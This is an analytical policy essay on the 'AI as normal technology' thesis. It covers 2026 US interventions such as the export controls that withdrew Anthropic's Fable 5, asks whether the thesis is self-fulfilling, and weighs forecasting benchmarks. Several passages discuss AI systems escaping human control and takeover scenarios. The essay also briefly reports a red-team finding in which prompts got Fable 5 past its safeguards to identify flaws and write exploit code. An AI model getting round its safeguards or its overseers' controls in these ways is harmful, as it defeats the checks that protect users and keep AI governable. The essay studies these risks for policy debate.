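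Kapoor and Narayanan replied on 21 May in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They concede that their argument about slow diffusion doesn't cover misuse, because criminals, unlike hospitals, don't have to retrain staff and satisfy regulators before they can rely on AI. For misuse, their case depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

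Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence that defenders can come out ahead comes from computer security. For years, automated tools have searched software for flaws at a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them. Defenders have benefited more, because they have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. Even so, for a time fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and Kapoor and Narayanan think government intervention could plausibly have reduced the damage. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at risk. The precedent applies well to software, which a company can patch on millions of machines in days, but less well to biology, where a vaccine takes much longer.

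Thompson had not defined "extraordinary", so Kapoor and Narayanan did. They place measures on a scale based on three features, and the more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

1. It is precautionary: it restricts people because of harm that somebody expects, not harm that has occurred. This counts for more when a less restrictive alternative exists.
2. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
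3. It bypasses the normal process of government through unilateral powers, such as emergency declarations or executive orders.

The marks also apply to some of the measures that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. A law requiring firms to screen DNA orders would restrict them before any attack, even though they aren't the attackers, so it would have the first two marks and lack only the third. Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that screening is a light burden, which is probably right. But then the size of the burden matters a great deal, and the marks include it only in passing.

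### The nuclear comparison

Kapoor and Narayanan use nuclear weapons to show how demanding extraordinary measures are. Nonproliferation has required the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, decades of diplomacy, continuing expense and even military confrontation. These measures were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a requirement that is hard to avoid. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such physical bottleneck in AI, where the main techniques are well known and rival states can match the best models within months.

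A policy can do harm without being a mistake. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and about nine have them today. Treaties and inspections may not deserve all the credit, but most people would probably think that result justified a good deal of diplomacy. The military confrontation Narayanan and Kapoor refer to is over Iran's nuclear programme, and according to the headline of the article they link to, diplomacy has worked better than force. Some of the harm may therefore come from how governments enforced the policy.

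The nuclear regime is also less extraordinary by their marks than they imply. It does restrict countries before they do harm, and it burdens many that never wanted a bomb. But governments negotiated the treaty openly and their legislatures ratified it, so the third mark hardly applies. The treaty also lets countries run nuclear power stations under inspection. A comparable arrangement for AI might involve audits of a few very large developers without changing the rules for anyone else, which would be much less restrictive than the control over publishing and research that Kapoor and Narayanan fear.

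Kapoor and Narayanan's point about the bottleneck is stronger, though AI has a partial bottleneck in advanced chips. They call American export controls on chips a modest intervention and doubt that the controls can keep dangerous capabilities away from the public, because open models trail the best ones by only a few months. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Both views could be right if the controls only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a few months would be useful if defenders spent them preparing, so part of the disagreement is about whether governments would use the time well.

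Encryption, which the reply includes, is a better comparison. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Anyone can copy encryption software, just as they can copy an AI model, but encryption mostly protects people, so releasing it was less risky than releasing a model that finds security flaws.

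The reply also discusses regulating "abnormal" technologies, with nuclear weapons as its main example. Eight months earlier, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by the same two writers, had denied sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. The quotation marks reduce the inconsistency somewhat, because "abnormal" was Thompson's word. The writers could also say that it describes how governments have treated a technology, not the technology itself. But they explain the treatment of nuclear weapons by a fact about the weapons, their dependence on uranium. Once they accept that some technologies have called for exceptional treatment, they have to show that AI isn't one of them, and a general refusal to classify can't show that. The reply does give specific reasons, about chokepoints and defenders, and their case would be clearer if they rested it on those.

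### The June order

President Trump had planned to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May, the day the reply appeared, but put it off because he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that the delay followed calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June.

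Much of that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is about resilience. It gives officials 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry find software flaws and coordinate patches. It also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities improve their defences, and to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Kapoor and Narayanan had asked for much of this.

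The part about new models is more contentious. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to help decide which models are powerful enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under the order, none of this authorises a compulsory licence.

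On paper, the order has the first mark, since officials examine a model before it has hurt anyone. It barely has the second, because a company can decline. It has the third in form, because it is an executive order, but it doesn't require any developer to take part. According to an analysis in Just Security, an online law journal, the administration couldn't lawfully have made the scheme compulsory without a statute. Kapoor and Narayanan had rated the rumoured version of this plan as relatively low on their scale, and the published text supports that rating.

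In practice, the scheme has been less voluntary. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company said this shouldn't become "the long-term default". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the same day, described the order as a preapproval system in all but name.

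The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* explains that the government reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August and didn't publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was still asking which models the framework covered and who had access to it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy has gone to court to obtain it. Kapoor and Narayanan object to unilateral measures because these escape democratic accountability, and voters can't hold officials to unpublished rules. By that standard, the practice is considerably more extraordinary than the order.

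### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one new model on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for finding and fixing flaws in their own software.

Within days the government forced Anthropic to withdraw both models. Cai and Haslett (2026) report in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, for Politico, that Amazon's chief executive told the White House on 11 June that users could get around Fable's safeguards. Senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model voluntarily. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut the models off for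 everyone. Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, noted in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that American citizens had also lost access to Fable, though in theory they could still use it.

The controls clearly have the first mark. Nobody had reported a real attack. Amazon's researchers had shown that certain prompts led Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, which a Chinese company makes. That is Anthropic's own account, and Anthropic had every reason to minimise the problem. But if it is accurate, the controls kept from the public something that other models already offered. A less restrictive remedy also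 existed. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. (The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.)

The second mark depends on who was responsible. Kapoor and Narayanan would say that hackers are responsible for hacking, and that Anthropic only made a tool. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior administration official blamed the company, saying its reaction to the concerns had led to the controls. Ordinary law sometimes holds the maker responsible too. Regulators can recall cars with faulty brakes without waiting to see who drives badly. The 2025 essay gives developers and deployers the main responsibility for accidents. The second mark therefore fits misuse much better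 than accidents or misalignment, for which the developer may well be responsible. Even on the official's view, millions of users and the company's foreign staff had done nothing wrong.

The third mark applies in full. Congress authorized export controls to keep sensitive goods from foreign rivals, but here officials used them to take a product off the domestic market, through a letter that took effect immediately. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime, arbitrary and after the fact. It suggests that a long feud between Anthropic and the administration over military uses of Claude probably had more to do with the decision than fear of the model.

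Kapoor and Narayanan had warned in May that such measures tend to escalate. Two free-market analysts made the same complaint in June (R Street Institute, *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*, 2026). In October the Pentagon official Emil Michael argued that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, 2026). This is one official's opinion and not a policy, but it suggests that an emergency tool could easily become a permanent one.

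### Amodei's proposed law

In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law for the leading AI companies (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and it would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

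This would be the most precautionary of the three measures, since the state could intervene before a model existed. Whether it has the second mark again depends on the danger. A training ban meant to stop criminals from misusing the model would restrict people who aren't the criminals. But if the fear is that a company's system will escape its control, the company is the source of the danger, and restricting it is as ordinary as a safety rule for a chemical plant. The proposal lacks the third mark because Congress would have to pass it.

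The proposal would restrict companies for much longer than the June controls did, yet it has fewer of the marks of an extraordinary measure. This result is partly a strength of the scale, which considers how a government acts as well as what it forbids. Anthropic had asked for something similar when it restored Fable 5, calling for "strong regulation" with rules that would apply equally to all leading developers. Kapoor and Narayanan would still have reason to oppose the power to block training, because it resembles the licensing they reject in the essay and applies to development, whereas they want regulators to concentrate on use.

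Sacks objected for a different reason. Axios (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg* that he called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules written for its own benefit. The three marks don't cover this worry, since a law can pass through Congress in the ordinary way and still serve the companies that lobbied for it. The worry is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's fear of concentrated power, though. Testing requirements may be much harder for a newcomer to afford than for a giant. But the waiting period would hold back the companies with the strongest models and give their rivals time to catch up, which would be odd for a leading company to seek if it wanted to keep competitors out.

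### Does emergency government support the thesis?

The best argument that the episode fits the view of AI as a normal technology starts with how quickly the institutions acted. A government made a leading company withdraw its most powerful product three days after release. The company complied, repaired the fault and put the product back on sale within three weeks, and nobody had to outwit the model. Afterwards Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate the severity of such faults. Much of this resembles what happened when the self-driving company Cruise lost its licence, and it strongly supports the claim that institutions can govern AI.

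The episode also gives Kapoor and Narayanan some support on method. The controls cut off the wrong people and, as *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues, the government could hardly sustain them while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted roughly these problems for nonproliferation. Someone could reasonably conclude that ordinary methods, such as a published standard for safeguards with a deadline for repairs, would have worked better.

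The best case against the thesis is that the decision came from an administration that opposed AI regulation on principle and had rescinded its predecessor's rules. Yet, as Axios' *AI+ Government* described in June, it had slid into company-by-company interventions without clear rules. Ten days after signing an order that ruled out compulsory licensing, it took a model off the market. Its officials had just ordered a voluntary scheme, but they decided that the danger they saw couldn't wait for it. They may have misjudged the danger or acted partly out of spite, but a government facing a real danger would have had the same few tools. If ordinary methods fail whenever a new model causes alarm, the stronger claim is false even though the weaker one is true.

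Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May that policymakers could either invest heavily in resilience or "be forced to take extraordinary actions". They attribute such actions to the American state, where veto points have accumulated over decades and made it hard to pass laws or coordinate agencies, so presidents act alone. On this account, Congress had hardly tried ordinary methods by June, so they didn't fail. Only ten of the 30 days allowed for setting up the clearinghouse had passed, and no federal law set a standard for Fable's safeguards.

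That defence is fair, but it changes the claim to one that ordinary methods would be enough if governments became much better at using them. This is much less reassuring than the claim that control doesn't require drastic measures. It also makes the timing crucial. Kapoor and Narayanan expect dangerous capabilities to reach the public within months of their first appearance, while schools and small-town hospitals may need years to fix their computers. Attackers could reach them before the ordinary methods have had time to work.

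## Whether the claim makes itself true

Ordinary methods of controlling AI need time to work, and whether they get it depends partly on what officials believe. A minister who thinks nobody can control advanced AI has little reason to hire inspectors for it, while one who expects control to last may hire them early. A forecast that people will stay in control of AI could therefore help keep them in control. That would make the forecast hard to judge afterwards, because the control might have come from the nature of AI or from the confidence the forecast inspired.

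### Predictions that change their own outcome

The sociologist Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) describes an invented bank that is financially sound in 1932. One Wednesday, factory workers queue to withdraw their savings because they have heard that the bank is insolvent. The queue frightens other depositors, who join it, and by the end of Thursday the withdrawals have made the bank insolvent.

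Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In one of his examples, a false rumour that a bank is insolvent causes a run that ruins it, and whoever started the rumour can then point to the ruined bank as proof. In another, which is closer to the arguments about AI, two countries believe that war between them is inevitable, each arms itself against the other's supposedly offensive moves, and the expectation of war helps to cause one.

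In a footnote Merton mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", now usually called self-defeating. Before the year 2000, engineers warned that older computers would misread the new date. Companies and governments spent years on repairs, little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the repairs were necessary. Some forecasters want their predictions to prevent the outcome they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a patient's risk of a disease so that doctors can prevent it.

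Philosophers of science call a forecast that affects its own outcome reflexive. Merton thought this happened only in human affairs, since no prediction about Halley's comet alters its orbit. Adolf Grünbaum disagreed in 1956, imagining a computer that predicts a missile will miss its target and sends it that information, so that the missile corrects its course and hits. Roger Buck's "Reflexive Predictions" (1963) proposed a narrower definition, under which a forecast is reflexive only if whether it comes true depends on whether it is made public. The effect must also come through people who believe the forecast and act on it, and something about the process must be unexpected. The missile example doesn't qualify because a missile has no beliefs. The disagreement matters more in practice with AI, since language models learn from public writing, which includes forecasts about AI.

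Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, also requires that somebody misunderstand what caused the outcome. The depositors think the bank failed because it was insolvent, but it failed because they withdrew their money. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they understand this, so Biggs doesn't count their belief as a self-fulfilling prophecy. He drops the requirement that the belief be false at the start, because sometimes there is no fact to be wrong about. He asks instead whether a different belief would have led to a different result.

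In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously overtake them. According to Zuckerman's article in Prospect, the Mayo Clinic has since hired 55 per cent more radiologists, and it uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology. If medical students had believed Hinton, hospitals would have run short of radiologists and might have had to leave more scans to software. His forecast would then have looked correct even if the software were no better than it is now.

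### The charge

A critic could raise the same suspicion about the normal technology thesis.

1. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will stay in control of AI.
2. They advise people to act on that basis, by governing AI through familiar institutions and avoiding drastic measures.
3. If enough people follow the advice, control becomes likelier, even if AI would otherwise have escaped it.
4. When control lasts, supporters of the thesis count this as evidence that AI was normal all along.

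If all four premises are true, the evidence is weaker than it seems, because the advice helped produce it. Premises 1 and 2 are plainly true. Premise 4 is a guess about what supporters will say, and the accusation of circularity depends on it.

Premise 3 requires beliefs about AI to have large effects. Jedlička (2026) thinks they do, though his paper, *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises a different group of forecasters, who expect people to lose power to AI gradually. He says they assume that people won't change their behaviour in response to what they expect. He uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval that people cause because they think a technological singularity is approaching, whether or not it ever arrives.

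There is some evidence of a smaller effect. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that AI strategists who had doubted their own judgement because of hype found support for it in the essay. If the essay encouraged some of them to adopt AI more slowly, it contributed a little to the slow adoption it predicts. The essay may influence investors too. O'Reilly expects investors and entrepreneurs who hold the "normal technology" view to make different choices from those who hold the "singularity" view.

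O'Reilly also expects the more accurate map to win, because businesses that follow the less accurate one will fail. This limits how far a false belief about adoption can become true because people act on it, since a firm that wrongly holds back from AI loses customers to one that doesn't. Competition is weaker at correcting false beliefs about safety, because a careless company can do well for years before it has a serious accident.

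In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to provide most of the control over AI, with regulation strengthening it. A bank that wants to avoid costly errors will supervise its AI systems whether or not its managers have read the essay. If this is right, their forecast has little influence on whether it comes true. But that would weaken their appeal to human choice, since people would keep control largely for commercial reasons.

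### The authors' answer

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their forecast depends on what people do, which is why they call the thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction". Narayanan told O'Reilly that "we have the agency to shape it as normal technology". He and Kapoor could reasonably argue that this dependence doesn't count against the forecast. A doctor who tells a patient that she'll recover if she takes the tablets is both making a forecast and giving advice, and the forecast is still legitimate if she recovers because she followed the advice.

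This is a good defence by Biggs's definition, because Narayanan and Kapoor, like the British drivers, understand the cause. Their readers may misunderstand it, since someone who hears only that AI "is normal" may take it as a fact about the machines, like the boiling point of water. Biggs also notes that people who act on a social theory are often partly aware of their own role, but still need to believe that the theory expresses some underlying truth. Few governments, for example, would spend heavily on controlling AI if they thought control was only a convention.

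This answer makes the forecast conditional. The doctor has predicted only that the patient will recover if she takes the tablets. To predict that people will stay in control, Narayanan and Kapoor also have to predict that people will govern AI well enough. They describe their view as the median outcome, so they must think either that good governance is more likely than not or that people would probably stay in control even under poor governance. Given government conduct in 2026, including unpublished rules and improvised export controls, good governance doesn't look like a safe assumption.

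### An example with invented numbers

A made-up example shows how little a good outcome might prove. Suppose controlling AI either is easy or takes work. If it is easy, AI stays under control with probability 0.95 whatever people do. If it takes work, the probability is 0.9 with good governance and 0.3 without it. Someone who has no idea which is true would at first give each a 50 per cent chance.

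If governments govern AI well and it stays under control, that result is only weak evidence that control is easy, because its probability was 0.95 if control is easy and 0.9 if control is hard. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, raises the probability that control is easy from 50 per cent to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.9), or about 51 per cent. The other possible results would change that probability more.

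| Governance | Result | Probability if control is easy | Probability if control takes work | New chance that control is easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Control lasts | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| Good | Control fails | 0.05 | 0.10 | 33% |
| Poor | Control lasts | 0.95 | 0.30 | 76% |
| Poor | Control fails | 0.05 | 0.70 | 7% |

A long record of success helps surprisingly little. If ten countries governed AI well and all ten kept control, and their results were independent, the chance that control is easy would rise only to about 63 per cent. A single country that neglected AI and still kept control would raise it to 76 per cent. Merton used a comparison of this kind. White trade unionists excluded Black workers as strikebreakers, and exclusion left many of those workers with little choice but to take strikers' jobs. In industries where unions later admitted them, Black strikebreakers virtually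 disappeared. Nobody should neglect AI as an experiment, but countries will differ in how well they govern it. (A failure in one could also harm the others, so their results wouldn't really be independent.)

If AI is governed well and the outcome is good, supporters of the thesis therefore can't use that outcome to argue that AI was never dangerous or that the governance was unnecessary. Believing that control is probably easy isn't a good reason to govern AI less carefully either. If control takes work, good governance raises the chance of keeping it by 60 percentage points. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that control is easy should still expect good governance to raise that chance by 6 points, which is a lot when losing control could be a catastrophe.

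But the charge goes too far if it treats the good outcome as worthless evidence. Suppose there is a third possibility, closer to the superintelligence view, in which ordinary methods can't control AI and the chance of keeping control is only 0.2 however well governments use them. A good outcome after good governance is then 4.5 times as likely if control takes work as if control is out of reach. Someone who began with even odds between those two should, after seeing that outcome, be about 82 per cent confident that control takes work.

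Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is that institutions can govern AI, which would hold whether control is easy or takes work. A good outcome would be evidence for this claim even if their advice helped bring it about, because the advice could work only if AI was governable. But this reasoning applies only once AI is powerful enough for the rival views to imply different outcomes. In the rival scenario *AI 2027*, people also keep control for the first few years.

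A failure after poor governance would be harder to interpret. On these numbers, its probability is 0.7 if control takes work and 0.8 if control is out of reach, so it would be weak evidence about whether better governance could have prevented it. Supporters could say, perhaps correctly, that nobody followed the advice.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't say clearly whether control is easy or takes work. Their optimism about control without alignment suggests they think it is easy, but their emphasis on choice suggests it takes work. Both can be true if control is simple but someone still has to do it, as with vaccination. In that case "normal" is a risky word, because people tend to neglect things they think are simple.

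### When such a prediction misleads

A self-fulfilling prediction is harmless when people know that the result depends on them and acting on the prediction can bring about that result. A government that guarantees bank deposits makes them safer, because depositors no longer have a reason to rush to withdraw their money. But the guarantee can't make a bank solvent if it has lent all its money to people who will never repay it. Depositors who trust such a bank deposit more, which makes the eventual loss bigger.

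Biggs describes Charles Ponzi's fraud as an extreme version. After the First World War, Ponzi offered investors in Boston a 50 per cent return in 45 days, supposedly by buying postal reply coupons cheaply in Italy and exchanging them in America. He never tried to do this, and instead paid early investors their profits with later investors' money. Each payment made the scheme more believable, until it collapsed. Biggs points out that the belief in high returns was true for a while because people held it.

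Confidence in AI could follow either pattern. If the controls work, confidence leads companies and governments to invest in them and use AI sensibly. If the controls are weaker than they look, a few years without disaster could persuade companies to give AI systems more authority, and the next few years would seem to confirm that the controls work. The early record would look the same in both cases, as it would for a sound bank and Ponzi's scheme. Telling them apart would require deliberately testing whether the controls hold when an AI system tries to get round them.

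### Complacency

The opposite worry is that the prediction defeats itself, because people who expect AI to stay under control stop working to control it. In the AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and the *AI 2027* team raise a similar worry. They think Narayanan and Kapoor's category of "speculative" risk encourages policymakers to do nothing about dangers they can't yet confirm.

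The *AI 2027* team draw a comparison with the start of the Covid pandemic. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought. One saw the virus spreading exponentially in Wuhan and expected a pandemic, while the other was less worried because very bad scenarios are usually unlikely. The team think that officials should have acted on their best guess at the time, and that people who are very uncertain about a danger too often behave as if they were certain of safety. They make a similar point about distant dangers, using the example of antibiotics, which earlier generations overprescribed and many bacteria now resist.

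This is a somewhat unfair description of Narayanan and Kapoor's advice, though the *AI 2027* team acknowledge that they are interpreting it. A government that followed all of the advice would be far from complacent, because it would set up early warning systems, protect whistleblowers, strengthen its defences and be ready to change course. Narayanan and Kapoor also deny in the guide that they mean "nothing to see here, move along".

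The worry applies better to people who remember the forecast and forget the list. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that keeping control of AI takes work and that governments have an 80 per cent chance of governing it well. The chance of keeping control is then 78 per cent. If the word "normal" reassures enough officials to cut the chance of good governance to 50 per cent, the chance of keeping control falls to 60 per cent. Nobody has measured whether the word has this effect. Many people who use it publicly want more regulation of AI, but some executives found the essay reassuring.

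Fear may also prompt some of the work that Narayanan and Kapoor want institutions to do. New York passed much of its early factory safety law after the Triangle fire killed 146 garment workers in 1911 and caused public outrage. Jedlička sees early signs of organised resistance to AI in hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data and the 2023 strike by American screenwriters, who demanded rules on the use of AI. If the public came to see AI as ordinary before the rules were in place, institutions would be under less pressure to write them.

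Alarm can defeat itself too, sometimes in a good way. If warnings about superintelligence led companies to take precautions that worked, the people who gave the warnings would look foolish, like the engineers who fixed the Y2K bug. But alarm can also turn into fatalism. Someone convinced that no institution can control AI has no reason to improve institutions, so Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to insist that control is possible.

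### The countercharge

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar accusation against the other side, arguing that nonproliferation tends to increase "the very risks" it is supposed to prevent. If governments fear an uncontrollable system and let only a few companies build the strongest models, only those companies' researchers have the access needed to study the models' safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor think fear of superintelligence also affects how companies design AI. A developer that doesn't trust its customers may prefer to let the AI make the safety decisions. To judge whether a request is malicious, the AI needs more information about the person making it, such as their web search history. The developer may also keep groups of cooperating AI systems under its own control, alongside ordinary organisations, instead of letting those organisations fit AI into their existing work. Each step gives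 AI more independence, more data or more ability to organise. Narayanan and Kapoor think the danger comes from an AI system's power, not its intelligence, so they conclude that people who fear superintelligence could end up building something like it.

The *AI 2027* team call part of this a strawman. They don't want to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone, and they doubt that more than a tiny minority of safety groups do. They expect the companies' own systems to become dangerous long before open ones, so they would regulate the companies first and seek treaties between countries. Such rules, they think, would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of losing control, and would help open models compete. They also doubt that spreading AI widely makes a society better at responding to shocks. For example, they suggest that a government that suddenly needed to cut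 off money to terrorists could do so more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

Other people who take superintelligence seriously also worry about concentrated power, so fear of superintelligence doesn't commit anyone to centralising it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI could put almost all global power in the hands of one country, one company or even one person, and that automated armies could make coups easier. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues against a national race to superintelligence partly because liberal democracy would be unlikely to survive even if the United States won. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widely spread AI is "automatically safe".

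Asking Biggs's question, whether a different belief would have led to a different result, reveals another weakness in the countercharge. Companies would probably give AI systems access to people's files and messages even if nobody feared superintelligence, because customers find such systems useful. Training the strongest models is also so expensive that only a few companies would do it anyway. Fear may speed up this concentration, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. The resulting danger also differs somewhat from the one people feared, because a company with too much power is still a group of people whom courts and voters might restrain, whereas *AI 2027* describes a system that nobody can restrain.

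The countercharge is stronger against particular measures. When OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to vetted organisations, a few officials and executives decided who could use it, much as Narayanan and Kapoor had feared. Amodei's proposed waiting period would hold back the leading companies instead, but the official who decided which companies it covered and when it ended would still have considerable power over the industry.

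## Whether the claim can be tested

A forecast is hard to judge if it influences its own outcome, and even harder if it fits every outcome. Critics suspect that the normal technology thesis fits almost any outcome. In the AI Futures Project's reply to the essay, Scott Alexander and the *AI 2027* team complain that they couldn't get Narayanan and Kapoor to name a probability of transformative AI by any particular year.

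Narayanan and Kapoor's writing offers support to both sides of the dispute over whether the claim can be tested. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay makes predictions, without probabilities, that are meant to show whether AI is behaving like normal technology. Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that many readers find the thesis "almost tautological", and they declined to describe what 2035 or 2045 would look like. They thought the thesis worth stating anyway, because the superintelligence view contradicts it and seems just as obvious to the people who hold it.

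Two contradictory views can't both be true by definition, so the thesis must claim something that could be false. It would be false if, for example, an AI system gained power that no firm, court or government could take back. But by the time anyone observed this, it would be too late to change course, so a useful test has to produce a result earlier.

### Popper and Lakatos

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory has to rule something out. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he complained that when Marx's predictions failed, his followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Popper would probably not count the core of the normal technology thesis as science, because almost anything that happens in the next few years will fit the claim that capabilities pass through institutions before they affect people. He would prefer the prediction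 that AI won't beat people at forecasting elections, because comparing their forecasts with the results could refute it.

Imre Lakatos thought this too strict. In a 1970 essay, he argued that scientists always protect a "hard core" of assumptions and adjust the claims around it when results go wrong. He thought this was reasonable as long as the adjustments led to new predictions that came true. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. In 1846 they found Neptune. Lakatos called a research programme "degenerating" when its adjustments only explained failures after the fact. He accepted that people might keep working on such a programme for a while, but he expected them to admit its record.

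Lakatos's approach suits a worldview better than Popper's does, and Narayanan has suggested something close to it. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in *Asterisk* magazine in April 2025, he and Cotra discussed how to test their views. Narayanan said that forecasters get clear yes-or-no answers only by asking very narrow questions. He wanted to collect indicators and predictions from each worldview, gather data, and have people judge which worldview fits the data better.

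Narrow questions can measure the wrong thing. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting website Metaculus that defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam answers in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95 per cent chance by 2040, although a machine that passed the exams might still be unable to do anyone's job. Narayanan's alternative relies on qualified judges, but most of them already belong to one of the camps.

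### Forecasting elections and wars

The essay's most testable prediction is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if they work in teams and use simple automated tools. Narayanan and Kapoor base this prediction on what they call irreducible error. Chance partly decides every election, so even an ideal forecaster would often be wrong, and they think the best human forecasters are already nearly that good.

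Metaculus runs a fairly direct test. In its tournaments, professional forecasters compete against bots, which are programs that use AI models to research a question and estimate a probability. The questions are about events that haven't happened yet. In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the top bots scored against a team of professionals. Zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

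| Round | Bot team's score against the professionals | Were the professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In the summer round, ten professionals faced the ten best bots. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between their scores more than 90 per cent of the time. The professionals did better individually, and four of them beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the result depends a good deal on which bots Metaculus counts.

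Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. Alexander's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026) reports that Metaculus users gave a bot a 15 per cent chance of winning the summer cup. A bot won, the first time one had, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). With so few questions, luck plays a large part.

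Results from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with "superforecasters" (people with exceptional records of accuracy), support the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that its data could no longer distinguish the best system, built by the company Cassi AI, from the superforecasters. On questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

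Others dispute this result. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the dispute, but the institute itself says the extrapolation gets less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026. According to *The copier line*, ForecastBench shows its entrants the market's current price, yet 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on a different kind of evidence, papers that test AI on questions already settled, because the answers can leak into the material the AI uses.

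The prediction therefore still holds, but only narrowly, because it allows AI to equal the best people and AI has roughly done that. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he thinks the best models are now close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions. His view is useful evidence because he wrote a year earlier that the models couldn't compete, although he also works with an AI forecasting company.

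Alexander calls the prediction "a great test case", and the two sides agree beforehand what a result would mean. He generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, but says he has thought about this prediction longer than any of their others without finding a decisive refutation. If bots reach the level of the best people and then level off, he would take that as a sign that Narayanan and Kapoor might also be right about persuasion and research. If the bots keep improving at their present rate, they should be well past the best people by mid-2027. Alexander expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

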